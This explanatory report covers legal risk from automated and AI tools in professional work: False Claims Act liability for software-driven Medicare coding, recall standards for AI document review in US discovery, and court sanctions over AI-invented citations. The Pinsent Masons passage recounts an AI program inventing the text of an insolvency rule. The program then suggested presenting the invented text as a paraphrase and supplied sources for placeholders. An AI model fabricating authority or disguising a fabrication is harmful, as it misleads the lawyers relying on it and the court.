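The False Claims Act lets the US government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or causes someone else to submit one. It covers federal programmes such as Medicare, which mainly insures people over 65. "Knowingly" includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of whether the claim is true. The government need not prove an intent to defraud, but an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness is not enough. In its 2023 *SuperValu* decision, the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed, so a lawyer cannot defend a claim by later finding a reasonable reading of the rules that the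 defendant never held.

A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 for each false claim at 2025 rates. Prompt disclosure and full cooperation can reduce the multiple to two. Employees have a strong reason to report, because a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

A provider must return a Medicare overpayment even if it resulted from an innocent error. The deadline is 60 days after the provider identifies the overpayment, and the duty reaches back up to six years. Under Medicare rules in effect since January 2025, a provider has identified an overpayment once it knows of it or recklessly disregards it, and a good-faith investigation suspends the deadline for up to 180 days. A provider that knowingly keeps the money after the deadline can be liable under the False Claims Act, even if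 the original claim was an honest mistake.

A hospital that adopts a 95% target accepts in advance that some codes will be wrong. That alone is unlikely to count as reckless, since human coders make mistakes too. The risk begins when the hospital learns of a pattern of errors that raises its income. Failing to check for errors is no defence, because a hospital that lets software bill thousands of charts without sampling them risks being accused of reckless disregard.

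### One hospital corrects the pattern, another ignores it

Suppose software codes 10,000 Medicare charts a year at each of two hospitals and overbills 3% of them by $200 each. Each hospital then has 300 false claims and $60,000 in overpayments. Both hospitals discover the pattern in a year-end audit.

The first hospital stops the software from billing the faulty code without review, finds the affected claims and returns the $60,000 on time. It should owe no damages or penalties, because it did not know the claims were false when it sent them and did not keep the money.

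The second hospital files the audit away and bills the same way for another year. For that year alone, it could owe $180,000 in tripled damages and at least $4.29 million in penalties. It would also be liable for keeping the first year's overpayments. When each overcharge is small, penalties make up nearly all of the potential liability, so the amount overbilled badly understates the risk.

University of Colorado Health (UCHealth) faced allegations much like the second hospital's. According to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, some of its hospitals automatically billed the top emergency code, 99285, whenever the number of times staff checked a patient's vital signs exceeded the number of hours the patient spent there. The rule exempted only visits under an hour. A two-hour visit with three checks would therefore be billed as one of the most severe cases, whatever the illness.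 The government alleged that UCHealth's coders complained repeatedly, that UCHealth answered patients' complaints one by one without changing the rule, and that Medicare's reports consistently marked UCHealth as a "High Outlier".

UCHealth agreed in November 2024 to pay $23 million, including $11.5 million in restitution, without admitting liability. The whistleblower, Timothy Sanders, received $3.91 million, according to the Department of Justice's *UCHealth Agrees to Pay $23M to Resolve Allegations of Fraudulent Billing*. UCHealth's system used a simple rule, not AI, but Arnold & Porter's *Beware of Automated or AI-Generated Billing Coding to Government Healthcare Programs* (2024) treats the case as a warning about both. The coders had apparently noticed the fault, so human review found the problem but did not lead to a correction.

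A provider that reports its own deliberate fraud can still have to pay for it. The Villages Health, a Florida provider, agreed in August 2026 to pay $541.5 million over false diagnosis codes that it had disclosed itself, according to Law360's *Bankrupt Villages Health System Agrees To $541.5M FCA Deal*. The Justice Department said the provider had fabricated diagnoses from 2020 to 2024, according to *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). The codes raised payments under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers receive more for sicker members. Leaving invalid codes in place can also lead to a claim. The Department of Justice's *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M to Settle False Claims Act* (2026) describes allegations that the foundation submitted invalid codes or failed to delete them.

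### From a sample to every claim

Auditors usually read the charts for a random sample of claims, work out the average overpayment per claim and multiply it by the total number of claims. If 40 of 400 sampled claims were overpaid by $300 each, the overpayments in the sample total $12,000, an average of $30 per claim. Across 50,000 claims, the estimated overpayment is $1.5 million.

The estimate's two-sided 90% confidence interval is about $1.13 million to $1.87 million. Medicare's auditors usually demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90% interval, about $1.21 million, which resolves the uncertainty in the hospital's favor.

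Under the 2001 integrity-agreement rules, a company whose 50-claim sample shows a net error of 5% or more must have a larger sample audited. The HHS Office of Inspector General requires the larger sample to estimate the total overpayment to within 25% at 90% confidence. That takes about 390 claims if 10% of claims are overpaid by equal amounts, and about 820 if 5% are. The 50-claim sample is only a rough screen, because if 3% of claims are overpaid, as at the two hypothetical hospitals, it would contain no overpaid claims about 22% of the time.

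Hospitals also run probe audits of claims from areas they already suspect. PYA's *Mitigating Risk While Auditing for Revenue Integrity* (2026) warns that these audits are not statistically valid. Applying their error rate to all claims would usually overstate what the hospital owes. Ross and Reep (2026), who presented that material, add that before expanding an audit, a hospital should understand the difference between the share of claims with errors and the share of money in error.

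Software makes some of this easier, because its faults tend to recur. If a fault affects every chart with a certain feature, the hospital can search for that feature and calculate the exact repayment.

### When the vendor is liable too

The False Claims Act covers anyone who causes a false claim, so a coding vendor can be liable even if it doesn't send the bill itself. The government would still have to show that the vendor acted knowingly. A vendor risks liability if it tunes its software to add higher-paying diagnoses that the chart doesn't support, or if it keeps supplying a version it knows overcodes. It should be safe if it sells a reasonably tested product and fixes faults when customers report them.

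Recent settlements show that the Act reaches beyond whoever sends the bill. Monogram Health, a care provider, agreed to pay $2.4 million over allegations that it caused the submission of false diagnosis codes, according to the Department of Justice's *Medicare Advantage Provider Monogram Health Agrees to Pay $2.4M* (2026). Law360's *DOJ Inks $56.5M Deal In Whistleblower Medicare Fraud Suits* reports that two firms that assess patients' health, along with one of their founders, settled claims over false diagnoses given to private Medicare insurers. None of these defendants was a software vendor, but the same wording in the Act would apply to one.

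The hospital remains liable for what it knew, even if the vendor has promised an indemnity. If only the hospital sees the audit results, it may be the only party with the knowledge required for liability. Sharing those results with the vendor gets the fault fixed sooner and makes it harder for the vendor to claim later that it didn't know.

### The dispute over rising bills

Insurers say AI coding is already raising costs. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) examines hospital claims paid by Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. In the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8%. At the other hospitals, it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%.

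The researchers then looked at anaemia after childbirth, which can raise the payment for a delivery:

| Hospitals | Anaemia coded, start | Anaemia coded, end | Transfusions, start | Transfusions, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia codes grew more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues call the transfusion rates flat, although they rose by half, from 0.8% to 1.2%. Still, the fast-growing hospitals added about 20 anaemia diagnoses for each extra transfusion, so most of the added cases were probably mild or doubtful. Some may have been genuine, since doctors often treat mild anaemia with iron rather than a transfusion. These hospitals also started at half the other hospitals' diagnosis rate, and about half of their increase only brought them level with the others. Better record-keeping is a less likely explanation for the remaining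 increase. At one outlier hospital system, an insurer's audit found that fewer than 20% of the maternity cases it checked met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

The evidence linking overcoding to AI is weaker than the evidence of overcoding itself. It rests mainly on timing, because the study did not compare hospitals that used the software with hospitals that did not. Wennberg and colleagues also cite government findings that hospitals were coding more severe cases between 2014 and 2019, before these tools were common.

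The same doubt applies to the cost estimates. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* puts the possible national cost at $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. In September 2026 the association estimated $942 million in extra costs for its own members' plans from 2023 to 2025. About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026).

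Coding vendors answer that their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the rise to sicker patients, the move of simpler cases out of hospitals, and changes in coding guidelines. It also accuses insurers of using automated tools to cut payments without reading the chart, and of exaggerating their own members' illnesses to get more from Medicare. Sicker patients could explain a gradual national rise, but not why anaemia codes tripled at some hospitals in three years and barely moved at others.

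The False Claims Act generally doesn't cover bills to private insurers, so these insurers rely on contracts, audits and lower payments, and hospitals can appeal. A better test of the software would compare changes at hospitals that adopted it with changes at similar hospitals that didn't. Coders who don't know which hospitals used the software would then check a random sample of the added diagnoses. Agrawal advertises a 4% rise in captured revenue at one emergency department that adopted CombineHealth's product, but only a check of the charts could show how much of that money the department had earned.

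## Document disclosure in lawsuits: how many misses a court accepts

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests, including those that damage its own case. Lawyers call this discovery. A party may hold back privileged documents, which are mainly confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice. It must therefore decide whether each document is relevant and whether it is privileged, and the legal system tolerates far more mistakes about relevance than about privilege.

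Companies keep too much email for lawyers to read it all. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a case in which handling 322,524 documents from start to finish cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. At that price, a million documents would cost nearly $2.5 million, which is more than many cases are worth. Lawyers therefore let software set most documents aside unread, and courts allow this even though some of them will be relevant.

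### How technology-assisted review works

Lawyers call this method technology-assisted review, or TAR. In its original form it has five steps:

1. Lawyers read a training set of documents and mark each one relevant or not.
2. The software learns which patterns of language go with each decision, and scores every other document for how likely it is to be relevant.
3. Lawyers mark a separate control set, which the software does not learn from, and compare their decisions with its predictions. If the two differ too often, they add training documents and try again.
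4. Lawyers choose a cutoff score. People read the documents above it, and nobody reads the rest.
5. Lawyers carry out a sampling audit of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones they have missed.

The cutoff resembles a routing threshold, except that the software completes only the low-scoring cases. A later form, continuous active learning, drops the separate training stage. As reviewers read, the software re-ranks the unread documents so that those most likely to be relevant come next. The reviewers stop when relevant documents have become rare.

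Lawyers using a language model write a prompt that describes what counts as relevant. They compare the model's answers with their own on a control set and revise the prompt until the two agree closely enough.

### Recall and the audit of the discarded pile

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a review finds. Precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. Poor precision wastes money on reading and producing irrelevant documents, while poor recall deprives the other side of evidence.

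Suppose a review finds 80,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000. Lawyers read a random 1,500 of the discards and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%. That implies about 9,000 misses among the 900,000 discards, so recall is 80,000 / 89,000, or about 90%.

Fifteen relevant documents are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of relevant documents in the pile runs from about 0.56% to 1.64%, or between 5,000 and 14,800 misses, which puts recall between 84% and 94%. Even if the lawyers had found no relevant documents in the sample, under the 3/n rule there could still be up to 1,800 misses.

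Lawyers call the 1% in this example the elusion rate. It can look reassuring even when recall is low. If the review had found only 8,000 relevant documents and missed the same 9,000, the elusion rate would still be 1%, but recall would be 47%.

A low elusion rate may still leave many relevant documents unfound, as in a patent dispute between two sellers of portable fans. Deal Genius, one of the sellers, searched its email by keyword, then sampled 2,397 of the discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. In his 2023 ruling as the court's special master, *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained among the 662,502 discarded. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

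The opposing company, O2COOL, then proposed an extra search term, which found 28 documents, all relevant. Favro thought it significant that the sample had contained none of them, but this is weak evidence against the sample, because a random sample of that size would contain none of the 28 about nine times in ten. His better reason to order another search was that Deal Genius would have to read only 50 documents.

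### What American courts have accepted

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, issued the first judicial opinion approving technology-assisted review (TAR). He relied on the quality checks around the software, and wrote that nobody could say when the review might stop until lawyers had trained the software and verified its results. In 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, he called a party's right to use TAR "black letter law".

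Neither decision set a minimum recall. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, reject the common belief that a review is complete at 75% or 80% recall. They argue that the target should vary with the stakes, so a patent case that depends on technical documents may need higher recall than a routine employment dispute.

Courts can tolerate missed documents under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(g), which requires a lawyer to sign each discovery response. The signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the lawyer believes the response follows the rules and is not unreasonable given the needs of the case. A lawyer can therefore meet this standard even if the search missed some documents, just as a doctor who took reasonable care is not negligent merely because the patient didn't recover. If a lawyer signs without making a reasonable inquiry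 and has no substantial justification, the court must sanction the lawyer, the client or both. Judges use a different rule against lawyers who file invented citations.

The most detailed guide to what counts as enough is Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, an order in a price-fixing case against chicken producers. The special master there was Maura Grossman, a researcher on document review. Under its protocol, a party that uses TAR draws 3,000 documents at random from three piles, and a lawyer who knows the case marks them without knowing which pile each came from. The table applies the protocol to the earlier example, with invented sample results and an extra pile of 40,000 documents that reviewers read and rejected:

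| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Implied relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 80,000 | 500 | 460 | 73,600 |
| Read and rejected | 40,000 | 500 | 100 | 8,000 |
| Never read | 900,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 9,000 |

Estimated recall is 73,600 / 90,600, or 81%. Sampling only the unread documents would have given an estimate of about 90%, because it would have missed the mistakes people made on the documents they read.

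The order treats an estimate of roughly 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but reaching that range is neither necessary nor sufficient, because adequacy also depends on what the missed documents are. Seven thousand copies of a newsletter matter less than one email in which two rivals agree on a price. If the sample shows that many important documents remain, the party has to keep searching and then repeat the test. A party that misses documents therefore usually has to do more work, and courts reserve sanctions for unreasonable searches.

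### How much human reviewers find

People who read every document may not reach a target of finding 70% to 80% of the relevant ones, though that target would be too low for a biopsy laboratory. In a well-known 1985 experiment that Ahmadia and colleagues describe, experienced lawyers who used keyword searches thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had found only about 20%.

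A study published by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026 directly measured how well people review documents. A team of contract lawyers eventually read all 45,004 documents in a set drawn from a public archive on the opioid industry. An expert then marked a random 1,000 without seeing the team's decisions, and found 73 relevant. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that the team had rejected 34% of the documents the expert marked relevant, so its recall was about 66% even though it had read every document.

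Some of those rejections were careless and others reflected disagreement about what "relevant" means, but the study doesn't show which were which. Cormack and Grossman collect earlier measurements of overlap, which is the number of documents both reviewers mark relevant divided by the number at least one marks relevant. Overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35.

Even a single reviewer can be inconsistent. When a state archivist judged documents twice, his two sets of selections had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.81. If he selected about as many documents each time, his second reading would have found only 75% to 89% of those he selected the first time. Software can't be expected to score 99% against judgments this inconsistent, so the 70% to 80% range in the chicken case looks less lenient than it sounds.

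### Language models against the human team

Redgrave's main purpose was to compare the team with Relativity aiR, a review tool built on a language model. The human team used older Relativity software that ranked the documents for them. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, reports the hours, and the expert's sample gives the rest:

| | Language model | Human team with ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
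| Recall (95% interval) | 88% (78–94%) | 64% (52–75%) |
| Documents selected, out of 1,000 | 224 | 120 |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Labour | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The language model found 17 more relevant documents but selected 104 more in total, so the other side has to read more irrelevant material. That is a good trade if missing a relevant document has serious consequences.

Cormack and Grossman object that the comparison let the human team overrule its software but let nobody overrule the language model. When they applied the team's decisions to both, the language model's recall fell to 59.5%, against 64% for the older tool. When they let the software decide in both cases, recall was 88% for the language model and 97% for the older tool, although the older tool had by then sent reviewers about three-quarters of the collection. On this evidence, much of the language model's apparent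 advantage came from removing the contract lawyers' final say.

Cormack and Grossman also trained an older kind of software on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions and found that it roughly matched the language model. Users of the older software could choose any point on a curve trading recall against precision, whereas aiR offered only two workable settings. Cormack and Grossman developed the older method, so they have a stake in the result, but Redgrave gave them the data and the method runs on an ordinary computer.

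Results also vary between document collections. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues ran aiR on 1,600 documents from a client's past case. Recall was 89%, about the same as in the opioid study, but precision was 85%, about three times as high. A law firm can't apply a vendor's accuracy figure from one case to another without sampling again.

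Cameron highlights a less publicised result, that the human team's routine quality check indicated 100% recall when the true figure was 64%. The check sampled only the documents the team had set aside, so it could not detect relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. The chicken protocol samples the documents reviewers have rejected for this reason.

Redgrave also showed the expert the language model's reasoning on 151 documents he had marked irrelevant, and he changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. He may have missed at least ten of 83 relevant documents, or he may have been swayed by fluent reasoning, which would be automation bias. Nobody tested whether reading the model's reasoning could also lead him to reverse his "relevant" decisions, and no second expert judged who was right.

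### Disputes over checking a language model's work

In January 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* found no authority declaring it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are relevant. Six months later, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a federal court in northern California let LinkedIn do so. Subscribers in that case accuse the company of monopolising professional networking. LinkedIn planned to narrow its files with 25 keyword searches and let aiR, a generative AI tool, make the final relevance decision on the remaining 204,444 documents, while people checked samples from each category.

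The subscribers asked the judge to stop the keyword filtering, extend aiR to all the files of 19 employees, and make LinkedIn reveal its elusion estimates and error rates. She refused all three requests. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains that a party that wants to investigate its opponent's search must first show a "specific deficiency" in what it received, and the size of the collection wasn't enough to show one.

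Peck, now at the law firm DLA Piper, calls this the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance (*Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, 2026). It is a modest precedent because it binds no other court and the subscribers never challenged the use of aiR itself. The court also didn't decide how many misses are acceptable, because it never saw an estimate.

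ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that this leaves the requesting side in a difficult position. Only LinkedIn can measure its elusion rate, and the subscribers can't demand the figure until they have found a gap some other way, such as by noticing that half of an email conversation is missing. The judge's rule prevents expensive arguments about searches that were probably fine, but it also protects bad searches until somebody notices a gap.

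Parties can avoid the problem by agreeing on tests in advance. On 7 July 2026, days after the LinkedIn ruling, another judge of the same court approved such an agreement in *James v. Cerebras*. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that each side must disclose its prompts and any changes to them, and must sample the documents that AI excludes, with a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. The parties expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%.

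That limit can still allow low recall. If a review finds 80,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000 documents, an elusion rate of 3% means it missed 27,000 relevant ones, for a recall of 75%. If it finds only 8,000, the same number of misses gives a recall of 23%. A minimum recall would serve the requesting side better when relevant documents are rare.

In March 2025, the same court had already told the parties in *Andersen v. Stability AI* that their protocol should deal meaningfully with validation, according to EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific*. That June, it let Uber audit samples of the decisions opposing lawyers had made about their clients' social media posts (JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*).

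A lawyer must still sign to certify that the inquiry was reasonable under Rule 26(g). ComplexDiscovery argues that when no person reads most of the documents, that inquiry consists of the prompts, the samples and the test records. A lawyer who can't explain those choices will struggle to defend the certification.

### Why privileged documents still go to lawyers

Before handing over the relevant documents, a party screens them for privilege. Software might flag those that mention a lawyer's name or discuss legal advice, and lawyers then read the flagged ones. Suppose 4,000 of the 80,000 relevant documents are privileged. A screen with 90% recall, which would be excellent in a search for relevant documents, would miss 400 privileged ones, and the opponent would receive them.

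Missing a relevant document usually harms the other side, so the law has to require parties to look for evidence against themselves. Lawyers already have a strong reason to check for privileged documents, because leaking one harms their own client and may reveal weaknesses in the case that the client told them about.

Lawyers are starting to use AI for privilege review too. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes language models that give a detailed rationale for each document and cheaper classifiers that only predict whether it is privileged. The supervising lawyer still has to understand how the tool works and where it fails. The LinkedIn order doesn't describe the company's privilege review, and it doesn't support leaving that review to software.

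Some privileged documents reach the opponent despite screening. Normally, showing a document to an opponent can waive the privilege, which lets the opponent use it and perhaps demand others on the same subject. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), an accidental disclosure in a federal case is not a waiver if the party took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. The parties may then dispute whether the screening was careful enough.

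Under Rule 502(d), a court can order in advance that disclosing a document in the case does not waive privilege, either there or in any other federal or state proceeding. The order can apply no matter how careless the disclosure was. The party that made the mistake notifies its opponent, who must return, destroy or set aside the document while any dispute about privilege is decided. The *Cerebras* agreement includes such a clause alongside its 3% elusion limit.

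An order of this kind makes a leak less harmful, which raises the break-even for review and lets lawyers leave more documents to the software. A leak can still do harm, because opposing lawyers who return a memo about the client's weakest argument still know what it said.

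## Court filings with invented citations: why the lawyer who signs is responsible

Judges depend on lawyers to tell them accurately what the law is, so one invented rule or case can lead to a fine, a referral to the regulator or even the end of a career. Courts are far more lenient about document searches, and a lawyer can certify one that missed a quarter of the relevant files and still have followed the rules.

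### The path of one invented rule

In March 2026 the law firm Pinsent Masons asked the High Court in London to approve a routine transfer of an insolvency practitioner's cases to other practitioners because he was moving to a new firm. The draft order would also have released him from liability for his work as a liquidator. Judge Mullen asked what power he had to order that, and the firm replied by quoting a rule that did not exist. In his ruling, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026), he used 59 pages of the firm's AI chat records to work out how this happened.

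A recently qualified solicitor, whom the ruling calls Lawyer A, had put the judge's question to an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program first returned insolvency rule 12.39, which covers inspecting court files. When Lawyer A asked about rule 12.37 instead, it produced an answer citing rule 12.37(5) as an express power of release for the court. Lawyer A asked for the exact words and got a convincing paragraph in the style of legislation, followed by advice to check it on the government's legislation website. Lawyer A apparently never looked up the real rule 12.37(5), which only covers who may apply when the person leaving is an administrator.

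Two supervisors reviewed the draft letter without knowing that AI had been involved, and either could have caught the error. A senior associate had once searched for such a power herself and found none, but she assumed that Lawyer A had found something she had missed. The partner in charge took the quotation at face value and replied that the letter looked "good to go". The senior associate then gave it only a cursory read, because the partner had already checked it.

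After both supervisors had approved the letter, Lawyer A asked the program for the rule's wording again. It could not retrieve the rule, and for the next quarter of an hour its answers repeatedly recommended checking the official text. One answer suggested, as a fallback, removing the quotation marks and presenting the passage as a paraphrase. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks but left "which provides as follows" in front of the passage, and sent the letter nine minutes later without telling either supervisor.

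Three people checked the letter, but their checks were not independent. Nobody had read the rule, and each supervisor relied on somebody else having read it. If each person had independently missed 30% of such errors, only 2.7% would have got past all three.

Mullen caught the error because he knew the insolvency rules well enough to be surprised. He looked up the paragraph, searched the rest of the rules for the same words and suspected AI when he found nothing. The application was unopposed, so no lawyer on the other side was looking for mistakes.

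The firm's second letter made things worse. Lawyer A pasted the real rule into the program, which this time gave sound advice to admit that the wording did not exist and withdraw it. Lawyer A instead asked it for reasons the first letter had mentioned rule 12.37(5). Meanwhile the senior associate, who thought the first letter was based on real research, told Lawyer A to explain that the passage was a summary "drawn from X Y and Z". Lawyer A pasted her message into the program, which replaced the placeholders with sources. The partner did not see the second letter before it went out.

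Mullen concluded that both letters had misled the court, though the supervisors had not intended to. He publicly admonished them and the firm, which paid its former clients' extra costs and reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), the regulator for solicitors in England and Wales. He considered contempt proceedings against Lawyer A but decided that the conduct looked more like a serious lack of care than dishonesty, and left the matter to the SRA. He wrote that if the firm had given the true explanation and apologised in April, he might have taken no further action beyond making sure it met its clients' costs.

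Pinsent Masons already had an AI policy that warned of invented material and required a qualified person to check everything. The firm told Legal Cheek that it had apologised unreservedly and was strengthening its oversight (*Pinsent Masons slammed by judge over junior lawyer’s AI blunder*, 2026).

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented content. It listed 1,598 cases on 9 June 2026, including 1,115 from the United States and 59 from the United Kingdom, according to Goodman's article on legal AI in the *Law Society Gazette*. By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The database therefore grew by nearly five cases a day, although some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin had only just found.

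Most of the American cases involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill counted 885 entries for them and 587 for lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. More lawyers now use AI, and judges and opponents have learned to look for its mistakes, so the rise doesn't mean the software has become less reliable.

The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. The 361 cases would amount to one in 277 if American lawyers had filed 100,000 such documents by October 2026, and one in 27,700 if they had filed 10 million. Both figures would leave out false citations that no one noticed, which Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, cautions are not tracked in the database.

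Not every lawyer listed was punished. The entries include warnings, and only 116 of the 587 American entries for lawyers record a professional sanction. The entries are also a poor basis for comparing products, because 466 of those 587 give the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". ChatGPT is the most common named tool, but research products sold to lawyers also appear.

### Errors that are harder to catch

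Citing a case that does not exist is the easiest error to catch, because anyone with access to a legal database can search for the case name in a minute, and software can automate the search. According to Social Science Space, fabricated citations were the most common type of error in the incidents recorded up to December 2025, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations. Fabricated citations may rank first partly because they are so easy to find.

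A real case that the lawyer misdescribes takes longer to check, because somebody has to read it. The Pinsent Masons letter contained a similar error, and confirming only that Rule 12.37(5) exists would not have caught it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not appear in the real cases he had cited. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

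The hardest error to catch is an argument or contract clause that looks right but is wrong for the client. David Howorth of Avvoka, which makes contract-drafting software, said on LinkedIn that this review problem is now building up, Goodman reports. Reviewers have no official text to compare the clause with. Suppose a hospital buys software mainly to protect patient records, and the contract limits what the supplier must pay for failures to £100,000. If an AI drafts the limit so that it also covers data breaches, every sentence may be legally sound, and only someone who knows what the hospital wanted would object.

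The opponent in a lawsuit has a reason to look for such mistakes, but a signed contract has no opponent to check it. Alex Smith of iManage, which makes document software for law firms, told Goodman that mistakes in contracts will stay hidden until something goes wrong. Checking every citation in a legal argument also won't reveal an important case that the software left out. Charlotin's database therefore mostly contains errors that people are good at finding.

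### How often legal research tools are wrong

Few researchers have measured how often legal AI tools hallucinate. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues found that AI research tools made for lawyers hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools search a library of real legal documents, and a language model then writes an answer from the results. That makes invented cases less likely, but the model can still misread a real one.

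The tests date from 2024, so current products probably do better, and some of the questions contained deliberate traps. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how many citations in an ordinary filing are false. But in April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal publisher behind Westlaw. Vaquill reports the court's view that false citations remain a risk even with tools from trusted legal suppliers.

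Even a much lower error rate would justify looking up every citation. Suppose a check costs $25 and the only loss from a false citation is $3,000, the median sum recorded in cases involving American lawyers. If every false citation led to that loss, checking would save money whenever the chance of an error exceeded 0.8%. If courts caught only one false citation in ten, the threshold would rise to about 8%. These estimates leave out the harm to the client and to the lawyer's reputation, which may well be larger than the fine.

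### Who has to check

In American federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing a filing, a lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal positions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. What counts as reasonable depends on the task, as it does with document searches. A lawyer can look up all ten cases cited in a brief, even though they could not read every email in a collection of a million.

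Rule 11 also normally makes a law firm share responsibility for what its lawyers sign. It bars courts from fining a client for a legal argument that the client's lawyer got wrong. Clients hire lawyers because they can't judge such arguments themselves, so this protection makes sense.

In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association, the main professional body for American lawyers, advised that managers must set clear policies on generative AI and that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. It gave no accuracy target.

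Some courts want lawyers to state that they have checked their citations. UNC Law Library reports a Florida rule that requires filings to include a statement that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it. Such a statement adds little to the legal duty, but it might have helped at Pinsent Masons, where each supervisor assumed that someone else had looked up the rule.

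The leading English authority is *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), which the High Court decided on 6 June 2025. Frederick Ayinde's barrister had cited invented cases in his claim against a London council. Ritchie (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, had already dealt with wasted costs, which lawyers pay personally when their conduct has caused needless expense. At the later hearing, the barrister admitted negligence but denied deliberately using AI for research, and suggested that she might have unknowingly relied on AI answers in Google searches. The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that the court found the threshold for contempt was met because she had either knowingly included fake citations or hidden how far she used AI. The court did not start contempt proceedings.

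Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. Lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research have the same duty, just as they would if they relied on a trainee's work. She also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that courts would ask whether they had done so. Under the SRA's code, solicitors remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf.

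The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, some from senior judges (Global Legal Post, *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*). The regulator expanded its guidance on supervision in June 2026 (New Law Journal). In August, it issued a formal warning, *Misuse of AI* (SRA, 2026), to every firm it regulates.

Firms can also make it harder for AI work to pass unnoticed. Michael Kennedy of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard told Goodman that anyone there who passes on work created with AI must say so, confirm they have checked it and be able to provide the sources. Under that rule, Lawyer A would have had to tell both supervisors where the quotation came from. The firm's own AI model isn't connected to the main legal databases, and it answers legal questions by directing users to them.

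### What lawyers have had to pay

English courts can admonish a lawyer publicly, order costs, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator, start contempt proceedings or involve the police. Sharp held that admonishment alone would seldom be enough. The table shows how six cases ended, with the American ones as Vaquill describes them and the English one from *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026):

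| Case | How the lawyers handled the error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, 2023 | Made false and misleading statements to the court | $5,000 penalty |
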